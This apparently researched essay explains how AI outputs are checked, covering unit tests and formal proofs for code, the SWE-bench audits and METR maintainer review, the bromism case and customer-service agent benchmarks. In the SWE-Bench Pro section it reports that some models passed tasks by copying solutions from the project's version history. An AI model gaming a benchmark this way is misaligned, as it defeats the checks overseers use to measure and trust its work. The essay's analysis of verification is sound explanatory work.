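# How the checking of AI outputs differs between structured tasks and open-ended, high-stakes work

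## What it means to check an AI output

Large language models, the systems behind coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write code, answer customers, draft legal filings and give medical information. The fluency of their output gives little indication of whether it is right. Verification, or checking, is any procedure for deciding whether a particular output is good enough to use. It may involve running a program that takes a second, comparing the output with a written policy, using another model, or having a person read the text.

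How well an AI output can be checked depends heavily on the use. A structured application, such as writing code that comes with tests or issuing refunds under a written policy, has a limited range of actions and a stated standard of correctness. In an open-domain application, such as legal research or medical advice, nobody can list the questions and the acceptable answers in advance.

### Two errors and how they came to light

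Suppose a programmer lets a coding assistant complete a small function, isLeapYear, which should return true when a year is a leap year. Mughal and Bilal (2026) use this function as the running example in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of how language models help to test software. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. If the assistant's code checks only for divisibility by 4, it wrongly returns true for 1900. The programmer's test suite, a file of inputs paired with their expected results, lists false for that year, so the programmer sees a failed test within seconds, before anyone has relied on the faulty code.

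*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. For three months he had eaten sodium bromide instead of table salt to remove chloride from his diet. He told his doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in the hospital.

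The doctors never saw the conversation, but the dates point to ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, which OpenAI has long since replaced. When they asked version 3.5 a similar question, the reply included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. The doctors suspect that the swap made sense for some other purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the answer was correct for that purpose but dangerous as dietary advice. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of use, which tell people not to treat the output as their sole source of truth. That left the checking to the man, who discovered the problem when he fell ill.

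### Oracles, false accepts and false rejects

The right verdict eventually came from a line in the test file for the leap-year function and from the illness for the dietary advice. Software testers call such a source an oracle. A compiler, an answer key or an observed outcome can serve as one.

The oracle is usually the hard part of a check. Any calendar gives the right answers for isLeapYear, but for most programs nobody knows the right answers beforehand, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what someone would cite to defend a verdict. For isLeapYear, that might be a written rule about century years, someone else's calendar program, or the existing code. Comparing against existing code reveals later changes but never a bug that was there from the start. When a language model gives the verdict, the only basis for it may be what the model learned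 in training. Just over half of the studies in their review reach a verdict without a written description of what the program should do.

People can also disagree about the verdict. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. The paper sets this problem aside and requires only a partial oracle, which can determine whether a given test should pass on a given version of the program.

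A check only approximates an oracle, and it can fail in two ways. A false accept is a wrong output that passes the check. For example, the faulty leap-year function would have passed if the programmer had tested only 2023 and 2024. A false reject is a correct output that fails the check, as when a program compares answers character by character and marks "0.5" wrong because the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training, cites an audit of mathematics checkers that measured false rejects. The four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, so the strictest wrongly rejected nearly half.

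The more common term "false positive" can mean either error. Gupta and Joshi use it for a wrong answer that the checker rewards. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) counts failures as the positive class, so it uses the term for the reverse, a criterion that the output met but the checker marked as unmet. The two errors have different consequences. A false reject wastes good work, but somebody may notice and complain. A false accept looks exactly like a correct output to the user who receives it.

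Feedback delay is the time between an output and the moment its correctness becomes known. It was seconds for the function and three months for the bromide. The delay can also be long in cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) ran a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method, in which two people read each image. Their main measure was interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. Measuring an error this rare takes a very large group as well as a long wait.

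### Checking an output and testing a model

A benchmark measures the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. If a model scores 90 percent, a hospital or software firm can expect about one wrong answer in ten on similar questions, but it won't know which one. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes consulting projects of this type, where the client expects the model to make mistakes and wants to know whether the error rate is acceptable. The error rate is useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, but someone using a particular answer still needs that answer checked.

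### How checkable a task is, and how much an error costs

How hard an AI output is to check and how high the stakes are vary separately, so a hard-to-check output may be low-stakes and routine work may still be risky. Four ordinary requests illustrate this.

| Output | What a check can use | Usual cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| A hobby script | Running it and looking at the result | A lost evening |
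| Payment code | Tests with exact expected amounts | Wrong charges, possibly to every customer |
| Holiday suggestions | Individual facts, but no list of good holidays | A disappointing trip |
| Medical advice | Guidelines and patient records; the outcome comes late | Injury or death |

A hobby script and payment code might share the same lines and pass the same tests, but the owner of the payment code can tolerate fewer undetected errors. Payment code is only partly easy to check. Tests can compare totals to the cent, but *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) observes that showing code is free of security vulnerabilities can take exhaustive formal verification or a full audit.

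Holiday suggestions also combine matters of taste with facts that can be checked. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports on an AI-generated blog post that recommended hot springs in northern Tasmania. Tourists went looking for the springs, which did not exist. One phone call would have caught this factual error, even though the request was open-ended and no reference work can settle which outing a family will enjoy.

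Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this distinction a mathematical form. Let X be what the model sees and Y the output it ought to produce. The share of the uncertainty about Y that X can resolve is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) measures the uncertainty in Y and I(X;Y) measures how much of it disappears once X is known. The shortfall from 1 has two parts. More information would close one of them: a missing file, a patient's history, a further blood test. No information closes the other, because the right answer depends on taste or judgment and has no fixed value. Formal proofs and fully specified code have no shortfall. Medical diagnosis has only the kind that more information can close. Open-ended advice and creative writing have the permanent kind.

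A scheme that classifies AI outputs by whether they are verifiable in principle puts a diagnosis and a holiday plan in different classes, even though they look equally open-ended in a chat window. But the scheme leaves out the time and money that checking takes. It counts a diagnosis as verifiable even when the decisive evidence arrives months after the patient has acted.

### What makes checking easy

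Time is central to the list of conditions that Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, has drawn up. Wei, an AI researcher, names five:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
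- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei is concerned with training, and claims that the more of these a task satisfies, the more easily AI learns it. The first four matter just as much to someone deciding whether to use an output. Ranking matters less when the decision is yes or no, and Wei notes that most benchmarks lack it.

The leap-year test easily meets the first four. The bromide advice meets only one, since everybody agrees that poisoning is a bad result. The poisoning took three months to show, and the evidence came from one patient. The evidence was also noisy, because the early symptoms looked like a psychiatric illness and bromide made the hospital's chloride test read falsely high.

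Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. Wei's examples include sudoku and a website on the scale of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can try out. A layperson trying the site would still miss a security hole. Cook adds equations, whose solutions can be checked by substituting them back in, and argues that an unreliable generator is acceptable wherever checking is this easy. For other tasks, checking takes about as much effort as doing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, means adding them again.

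Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Wei gives two examples: fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet such as "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. Much open-domain work consists of claims like these. Similarly, Cook notes that showing a problem has no solution is usually harder than showing that it has one, because the searcher never knows whether they have looked hard enough. Assurances that a medicine has no dangerous interactions, or that no court has ruled the other way, are negative claims of this kind.

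Open-ended mathematics is a middle case. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard problems and then judged their own steps, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the baseline is low, because a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on all the correct steps and so match the share written correctly without detecting a single error.

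People can also make outputs easier to check by preparing for it. Wei points out that a competition problem is trivial to check with an answer key, and a coding exercise is quick to check with enough test cases. For a request such as "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps but is not enough. Work done in advance can be reused to check thousands of outputs, but it is worthwhile only if the same questions recur. The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that the reference solutions are faulty for 11 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises.

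### A ranking of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, ranks these means of checking by strength, using two criteria. The first is soundness, or whether a pass means that the claim is true. The second is resistance to gaming, or whether the check prevents a system from passing without having established the claim.

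| Rank | Source of the verdict | Where it is typical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Tests that run the output | Coding agents |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| 4 | Citations and sources | Literature synthesis |
| 5 | A learned or proxy score | Systems that optimize an internal metric |
| 6 | Human expert judgment | Human–AI collaboration |
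| 7 | Agreement among AI agents, or logs | Multi-agent systems |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | Language models as judges |

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language and rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they are. But Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not capture the problem someone meant to solve. Parts of a single output can therefore have different ranks, with the proof at the top and the translation from plain English into Lean much lower. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked part of an output tends to make the unchecked parts seem more credible.

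Ding and colleagues rank human experts below automatic tests because tests are more independent. A persuasive text can mislead an expert, but it cannot change whether a test returns the expected value. In their clinical example, a system predicts the outcome of a medical trial, and no such test is available because the trial has not happened. A reviewer can confirm only that the evidence the system cites is real and that its reasoning is not obviously fallacious. An explanation of a chest X-ray, for example, can point to a real shadow on the lung and still arrive at the wrong disease.

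This ranking rests on argument, not measured error rates, and parts of it are debatable. For example, sources rank two places above experts, yet a check of sources would pass that X-ray explanation, while an experienced radiologist might well catch the mistake. A check's rank is best read as the most one could hope for from it, because the quality of the individual check also matters. Mughal and Bilal similarly argue that a defective specification can be worth less in practice than a well-tested reference program, although specifications are the stronger kind of oracle.

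### How many errors get through

A user ultimately cares about the residual error rate, which is the share of passed outputs that are wrong. It depends on the model's error rate *e*, the share *s* of wrong outputs that the check catches, and the share *r* of right outputs that it passes.

Take 1,000 outputs with *e* = 10 percent, so that 100 are wrong and 900 are right. Let the check catch 90 percent of the wrong ones and pass 95 percent of the right ones. Then 10 wrong outputs and 855 right ones get through, and about 1.2 percent of the 865 accepted outputs are wrong. In general,

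residual error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*r*].

If the check catches only half of the errors, 50 wrong outputs pass along with the 855 right ones, and the residual rate is about 5.5 percent, almost five times as high. False rejects barely affect the residual rate. Passing every right output would lower it only from 1.2 percent to 1.1. But false rejects do create work, because somebody has to redo the 45 good outputs.

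The formula also implies that a check is worthless unless *s* + *r* is greater than 1, because otherwise the residual rate is no lower than *e*. A reviewer who approves 95 percent of answers whether they are right or wrong has *r* = 95 percent and *s* = 5 percent, and leaves the error rate at 10 percent. If a system keeps generating answers until the check accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches 1 minus the residual rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the improvement over the unchecked model the verifier gain. In the example, the gain is 8.8 percentage points when the check catches 90 percent of errors and 4.5 points when it catches half.

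In practice, *s* depends on what the errors look like as well as on the check. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker, working without an answer key, that caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. With *e* and *r* held at the values above, that drop in *s* would raise the residual rate from 3.6 to 8.8 percent. But a stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so the actual residual rate depends on whether *e* or *s* falls faster.

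A check can be much better at passing right answers than at catching wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. The odds of a mistaken judgment were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At those odds, a check that passed 95 percent of right answers would catch only about a quarter of the wrong ones. If 10 percent of the answers were wrong to begin with, about 8 percent of those that passed would still be wrong.

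Estimating *s* requires running the check on outputs already known to be wrong and counting how many it catches. A programmer can do this in an afternoon by planting bugs in working code. When a patient's later health determines whether an output was wrong, known errors accumulate only as fast as the outcomes become known.

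## Automatic checks on code

Programmers have more automatic checks for AI output than almost any other users of AI. Most of these checks are older than language models, finish in seconds or minutes, and work the same way no matter who wrote the code. Each catches a different kind of mistake, so a change usually goes through several before it reaches the software's users.

### One change, from suggestion to release

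Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, discuss a real bug that is small enough to follow through the whole series. The bug is in a function from Commons Lang, a collection of ready-made Java functions. The function compares two pieces of text and should return true when their contents match. It has to accept text held in different types of object, including a String, which never changes once created, and a StringBuilder, which can grow. So "abc" in a String should equal "abc" in a StringBuilder.

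Suppose a coding assistant suggests this version, which contains the bug (CharSequence is the general type that covers both kinds of text):

```java
boolean equals(CharSequence a, CharSequence b) {
    return a.equals(b);
}
```

The compiler first parses the code, working out its grammatical structure. A missing bracket would make this step fail. The code above passes, but a lot of incorrect code does too.

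Next, the compiler's type checker confirms that every operation receives the kind of data it needs. It would reject a call that passed a number to the equals function. Such mistakes are common in AI-written code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a benchmark on which most incorrect programs failed because they had a type error or used an attribute that an object did not have. The benchmark uses Python, which reports these errors only when the faulty line runs, but a separate type checker can find many of them earlier. The equals function has no type error because it takes two texts and returns true or false, as declared.

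Static analysis searches code, without running it, for known problems such as a password in the source or a database query that includes raw user input. In this example, an analyzer can warn that the program will crash if `a` is null, Java's marker for a missing value. The assistant adds a line to handle that case, and the warning goes away. But the analyzer has no rule for when two texts should count as equal, so it doesn't warn about the real bug, which is in how the code compares them.

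Then come the unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs. The programmer writes four.

| First text | Second text | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| String "abc" | String "abc" | true | true |
| String "abc" | String "abd" | false | false |
| String "abc" | null | false | false |
| null | null | true | true |

All four tests pass, and together they run every line of the function, but the function is still wrong. The suggested code uses String's comparison method, which returns true only if the other object is also a String, so comparing "abc" with a StringBuilder that holds "abc" gives false. A test that compares the two types would expose the error, but only a programmer who had thought about mixing them would write it.

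Integration tests run several components together. They can reveal that one component sends dates with the day first while another expects the month first, even though each works on its own. They would find the equals bug only if a component in the test built its text with a StringBuilder.

In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches for crashes, error messages and slow responses before extending it to everyone. Real users supply inputs that no tester thought of. But the equals function gives wrong answers without crashing. If an online shop used it to compare discount codes, a few customers would see a message saying their valid codes were invalid, and the shop could easily assume they had mistyped them.

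A rollback restores the previous version, but only after somebody notices the error. It limits how many people the error affects, but it cannot take back a payment or an email that the faulty version has already sent.

In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, a review of 23 studies, Alenezi (2026) describes AI-written code as often correct in syntax but wrong in meaning. The parser and type checker catch few such errors, so tests have to catch most of them.

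### What maintainers think of code that passes

The best evidence on how far passing tests can be trusted comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a reported problem and the project's code from before the fix. In one task, the problem is that Django, a framework for building websites, accepts usernames that end in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used for grading. One set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other set, the regression tests, passes both before and after the fix, and shows whether the change has broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch (the proposed change) has to pass all of them.

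In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 such AI-written patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project, and these four came from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

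The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They lacked their usual automatic tools, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook a patch's lack of new tests, which favored the models. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the automatic grader as one the maintainers would have rejected.

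Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR treated that figure as the realistic maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

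The automatic grader's scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks, while maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment.

The adjustment seems fair in principle, because the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average. But with a sample of only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be roughly 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so it would persist either way. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

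Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because it was poorly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests missed a malfunction. A badly written patch may work today but cause trouble later, when someone has to modify it. Many rejections were for basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The problems also differed by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

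METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later models may do better. The study also gives only weak evidence on whether the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no change in the gap.

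### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

METR assumed that the tests rarely rejected a good patch. It had limited evidence for this, having found wrongly rejected patches for only 1 of the 27 tasks it checked. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, published in February 2026, suggests that the assumption is less safe for hard tasks. Experienced engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks (16 percent of the benchmark).

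In one flawed task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name chosen by the person who fixed the original problem but never mentioned in the task description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before its code runs. If maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that failed for such reasons, METR's gap is somewhat too wide.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation.

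The audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* checked the full set and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

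Overly strict tests cause false rejects, as with `get_annotation`, and so do task descriptions that omit something the tests require. Low-coverage tests cause false accepts because they check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers picked low coverage as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks and the agents did so in 4.1 percent, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. False accepts are probably harder to find in an audit like this because no error message points to them.

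The scores imply that models were passing broken tasks. If 30 percent of tasks are broken and a model passes 80 percent, at least 10 percent of all tasks are both broken and passed. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and cheating may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's version history.

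In everyday programming, false rejects do less harm than in a benchmark. A developer who sees a test fail over a function's name can change the name or the test in a minute, but nothing prompts them to look again at a test that passed.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Developers increasingly use AI to write their tests too. If a model's code is based on a misreading of the task, the expected results in its tests may well be based on the same misreading.

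Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs that models had written, leaving out programs with obvious faults. The tests detected about 14 percent of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25 percent when it started a new conversation and saw only the task description. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not raise detection to 25 percent.

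Both figures are low, partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to find. In the earlier example, where 10 percent of outputs are wrong and a check passes 95 percent of the right ones, catching 14 percent of errors would leave a residual error rate of 9.1 percent, and catching 25 percent would leave 8.1 percent.

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but it would not have revealed the problem. It averaged more than 95 percent for every model, whether the model wrote the tests after the faulty code in the same conversation or from the task description alone. The four tests of the equals function also had full coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage is a moderately good guide to how many bugs AI-written tests find when the model works from correct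 code, but a poor one when that code has a bug.

Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests for 318 Java functions, showing them either a version with a real bug or the corrected version. A test confirmed the bug if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one. Of the tests written from buggy code, 3.84 percent did this, compared with 0.46 percent of those written from corrected code. Showing models the buggy code also reduced the share of tests that exposed the bug, from 8.51 percent to 2.98 percent.

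In one case, a model given the buggy version of the equals function wrote a test that expects "abc" in a String and "abc" in a StringBuilder to be unequal. Such a test is worse than no test, because a programmer who later corrects the function will see the test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

More capable models also have this problem. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests when given correct code also wrote the most bug-confirming tests when given faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. They seem to be better at working out what code does, even when the code is wrong.

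The tests exposed more bugs when the model wrote them without seeing the code. Zhao and colleagues had the model describe what each function was meant to do, then write tests from that description alone. The average number of functions whose bug the tests exposed rose from 45 to 73. When the code stayed in the prompt with the description, the average reached only 52. Even at 73, the tests missed more than three quarters of the bugs, since a description that a model derives from faulty code can contain the same fault. Expected results that come from outside the model, such as a customer's worked example, don't have this weakness.

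### Formal proof

Tests check only the inputs somebody thought to try, while a formal proof covers every possible input. A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For the equals function, the specification could be that, for any two texts, the result is true exactly when they have the same length and the same character at every position. Nobody can prove that the faulty version meets this specification, because it fails for a String and a StringBuilder with the same contents. Attempting the proof would expose this bug, which four unit tests had missed. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* reports real examples from SWE-bench in which a project accepted a buggy change and fixed it later. The project's own tests could not distinguish the buggy version from the fixed one, but a formal specification could.

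Proving a program correct used to take experts years, so few programs had proofs. Now AI can write the proof and a proof checker such as Lean can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how this worked for the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that does the checking, accepted it.

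AI has also become good at verifying software, especially in small pieces. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in a standard benchmark for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that its agent Aleph completed every task in Verina, a set of single-function problems in Lean.

Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write and verify 43 multi-part programs based on real software. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5 with a 90-minute limit, proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 programs. The rest mostly needed a long chain of intermediate results that the agent never found. If even one specification is unproved, the program may still contain the bug that specification would have ruled out.

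### Why someone still has to read the specification

A proof checker certifies only that a program meets its formal specification, so a program can pass the check and still not do what people want. If the programmer had specified the equals function only for pairs of Strings, the faulty version would meet that specification, and the checker would rightly accept the proof.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an even simpler example. A function is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A function that always returns 0 therefore passes with a valid proof, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

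They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier research method for generating Dafny programs, and the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the results on the HumanEval exercises. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a Dafny program that specifies what must be true of the result. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the code eventually stops. This was not a fault in Dafny, and the earlier method did not call for postconditions. Still, the 99.1 percent figure alone would mislead a reader about how much had been verified.

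Requiring a real specification helps, but errors remain. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which every program must satisfy a separately written specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and software tools are correct, the specifications missed part of the task. Tests are therefore still useful after a proof, because each one compares the program with a concrete example of what somebody wanted.

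Specifications also leave things out. In the Vero experiments, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify, which was allowed because the specifications did not mention speed. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method cannot detect a specification that can be satisfied but is wrong, so people reviewed every specification by hand.

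Reading the specification for a large program is a substantial job. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, which had verified security properties of the library that handles encryption for the messaging app Signal. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean. It rests on about 26,000 lines that describe the desired properties and the workings of the machine, which people have to either read or trust. That is one line for every 250 in the proof, but 26,000 lines of dense logic is still as long as a fair-sized program. DeepMind's researchers also put two old, fixed bugs back into the code and confirmed that the altered versions violated the specification. This is a good way to test a specification, although it covers only the kinds of bug that are already known.

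Experts can get specifications wrong too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two bugs in the mathematical specification behind a verified cryptography library, and a third in one of the library's proofs. Cryspen, which makes the library, had said that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, and this is its own account.

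AI can draft specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies existing software, writes specifications for it and tries to prove them with almost no human work. It produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. A failed proof is useful whoever wrote the specification, because it gives a person something definite to investigate. A successful proof of an AI-written specification deserves more caution, for the same reason as a passing test written by the model that wrote the code.

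The proof checker is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. The release notes for Lean (2026) add that nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have the same bug. Running two independent checkers is therefore sensible, but the person who found the Lean bug showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda.

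Other failures occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of code that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The code exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text function and the compiled version that the computer runs. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and anyone who looked at the list for this one could have seen an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct.

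A verified program also runs on top of software that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, with automatically generated inputs. According to the passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. There were two bugs outside what the proof covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The other let an attacker make the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out.

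As AI does more of the coding and proving, specifications make up a larger share of the remaining human work. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) identifies translating informal wishes into a formal specification as the new bottleneck. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

One short specification can sometimes cover a lot of code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean. A correct translation keeps the meaning of the original, so the company could define correctness once and check every statement against that definition, with about two days of human work. Most new software has no original to match, so someone has to decide what it should do before anyone can prove that it does.

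## Rules, records and hand-offs in customer service

Shops, airlines and banks had rules and records for customer service long before they used AI for it. A returns policy sets out which requests employees should accept, and an order database records what they did. AI agents, which are language models that can look up records and take actions through a company's software, now work with the same policies and databases. It is therefore fairly easy to check what an agent did to a customer's account, but much harder to check what it told the customer.

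### One refund request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a request from a fictional customer, Mei Davis, to test customer service agents. Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The fictional shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She will take whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts, which are $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange.

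The agent first asks Davis who she is and looks up her name and postal code. The customer record serves as the oracle, because the details either match or they don't. A match shows only that the person typing knows Davis's details, not that they are Davis. On the phone, even the lookup often fails. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 simulated calls in six languages for *τ-Multilingual*. With OpenAI's and Google's voice models, the lookup succeeded in 81 to 85 percent of English calls but only 26 to 56 percent of Korean ones. Korean callers give the family name first, and the agents often entered the two names in the wrong order. These failed lookups are false rejects, which callers notice at once.

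Next, the agent finds the returns policy. The written rule is the standard for checking what the shop allows, but the agent also has to find every rule that applies. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a card. Given the card's recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that read only the page about freezing cards would follow a real rule but wrongly freeze the card.

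The agent can act only through the tools the shop provides. In Davis's shop, seven tools change the database and eight do not. Some of the shop's rules are built into the tools. If the agent tries to send her refund to a card that is not on her profile, the software returns an error, however persuasive the conversation has been. Other rules depend on the agent to apply them. In the airline version of the test, the number of free bags depends on the passenger's membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. An airline could build that rule into the software, since both facts are on record. The rule that a customer must confirm a return first is harder to build in, because the confirmation is a sentence in a chat.

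The agent then files the return, and the order's status changes to "return requested". This step has the most reliable check, because anyone who knows the policy can work out what the record should now contain and compare that with the actual record.

The record is much less useful for checking what the agent told Davis. If the agent says the money will arrive tomorrow and it takes a week, the database still looks correct. The record is also much less useful for judging exceptions. The test describes Davis as in debt and sad, and an employee might let her have both the return and the exchange if she asked. The record would show that someone made an exception, but two supervisors could disagree about whether it was fair, and no document would settle it.

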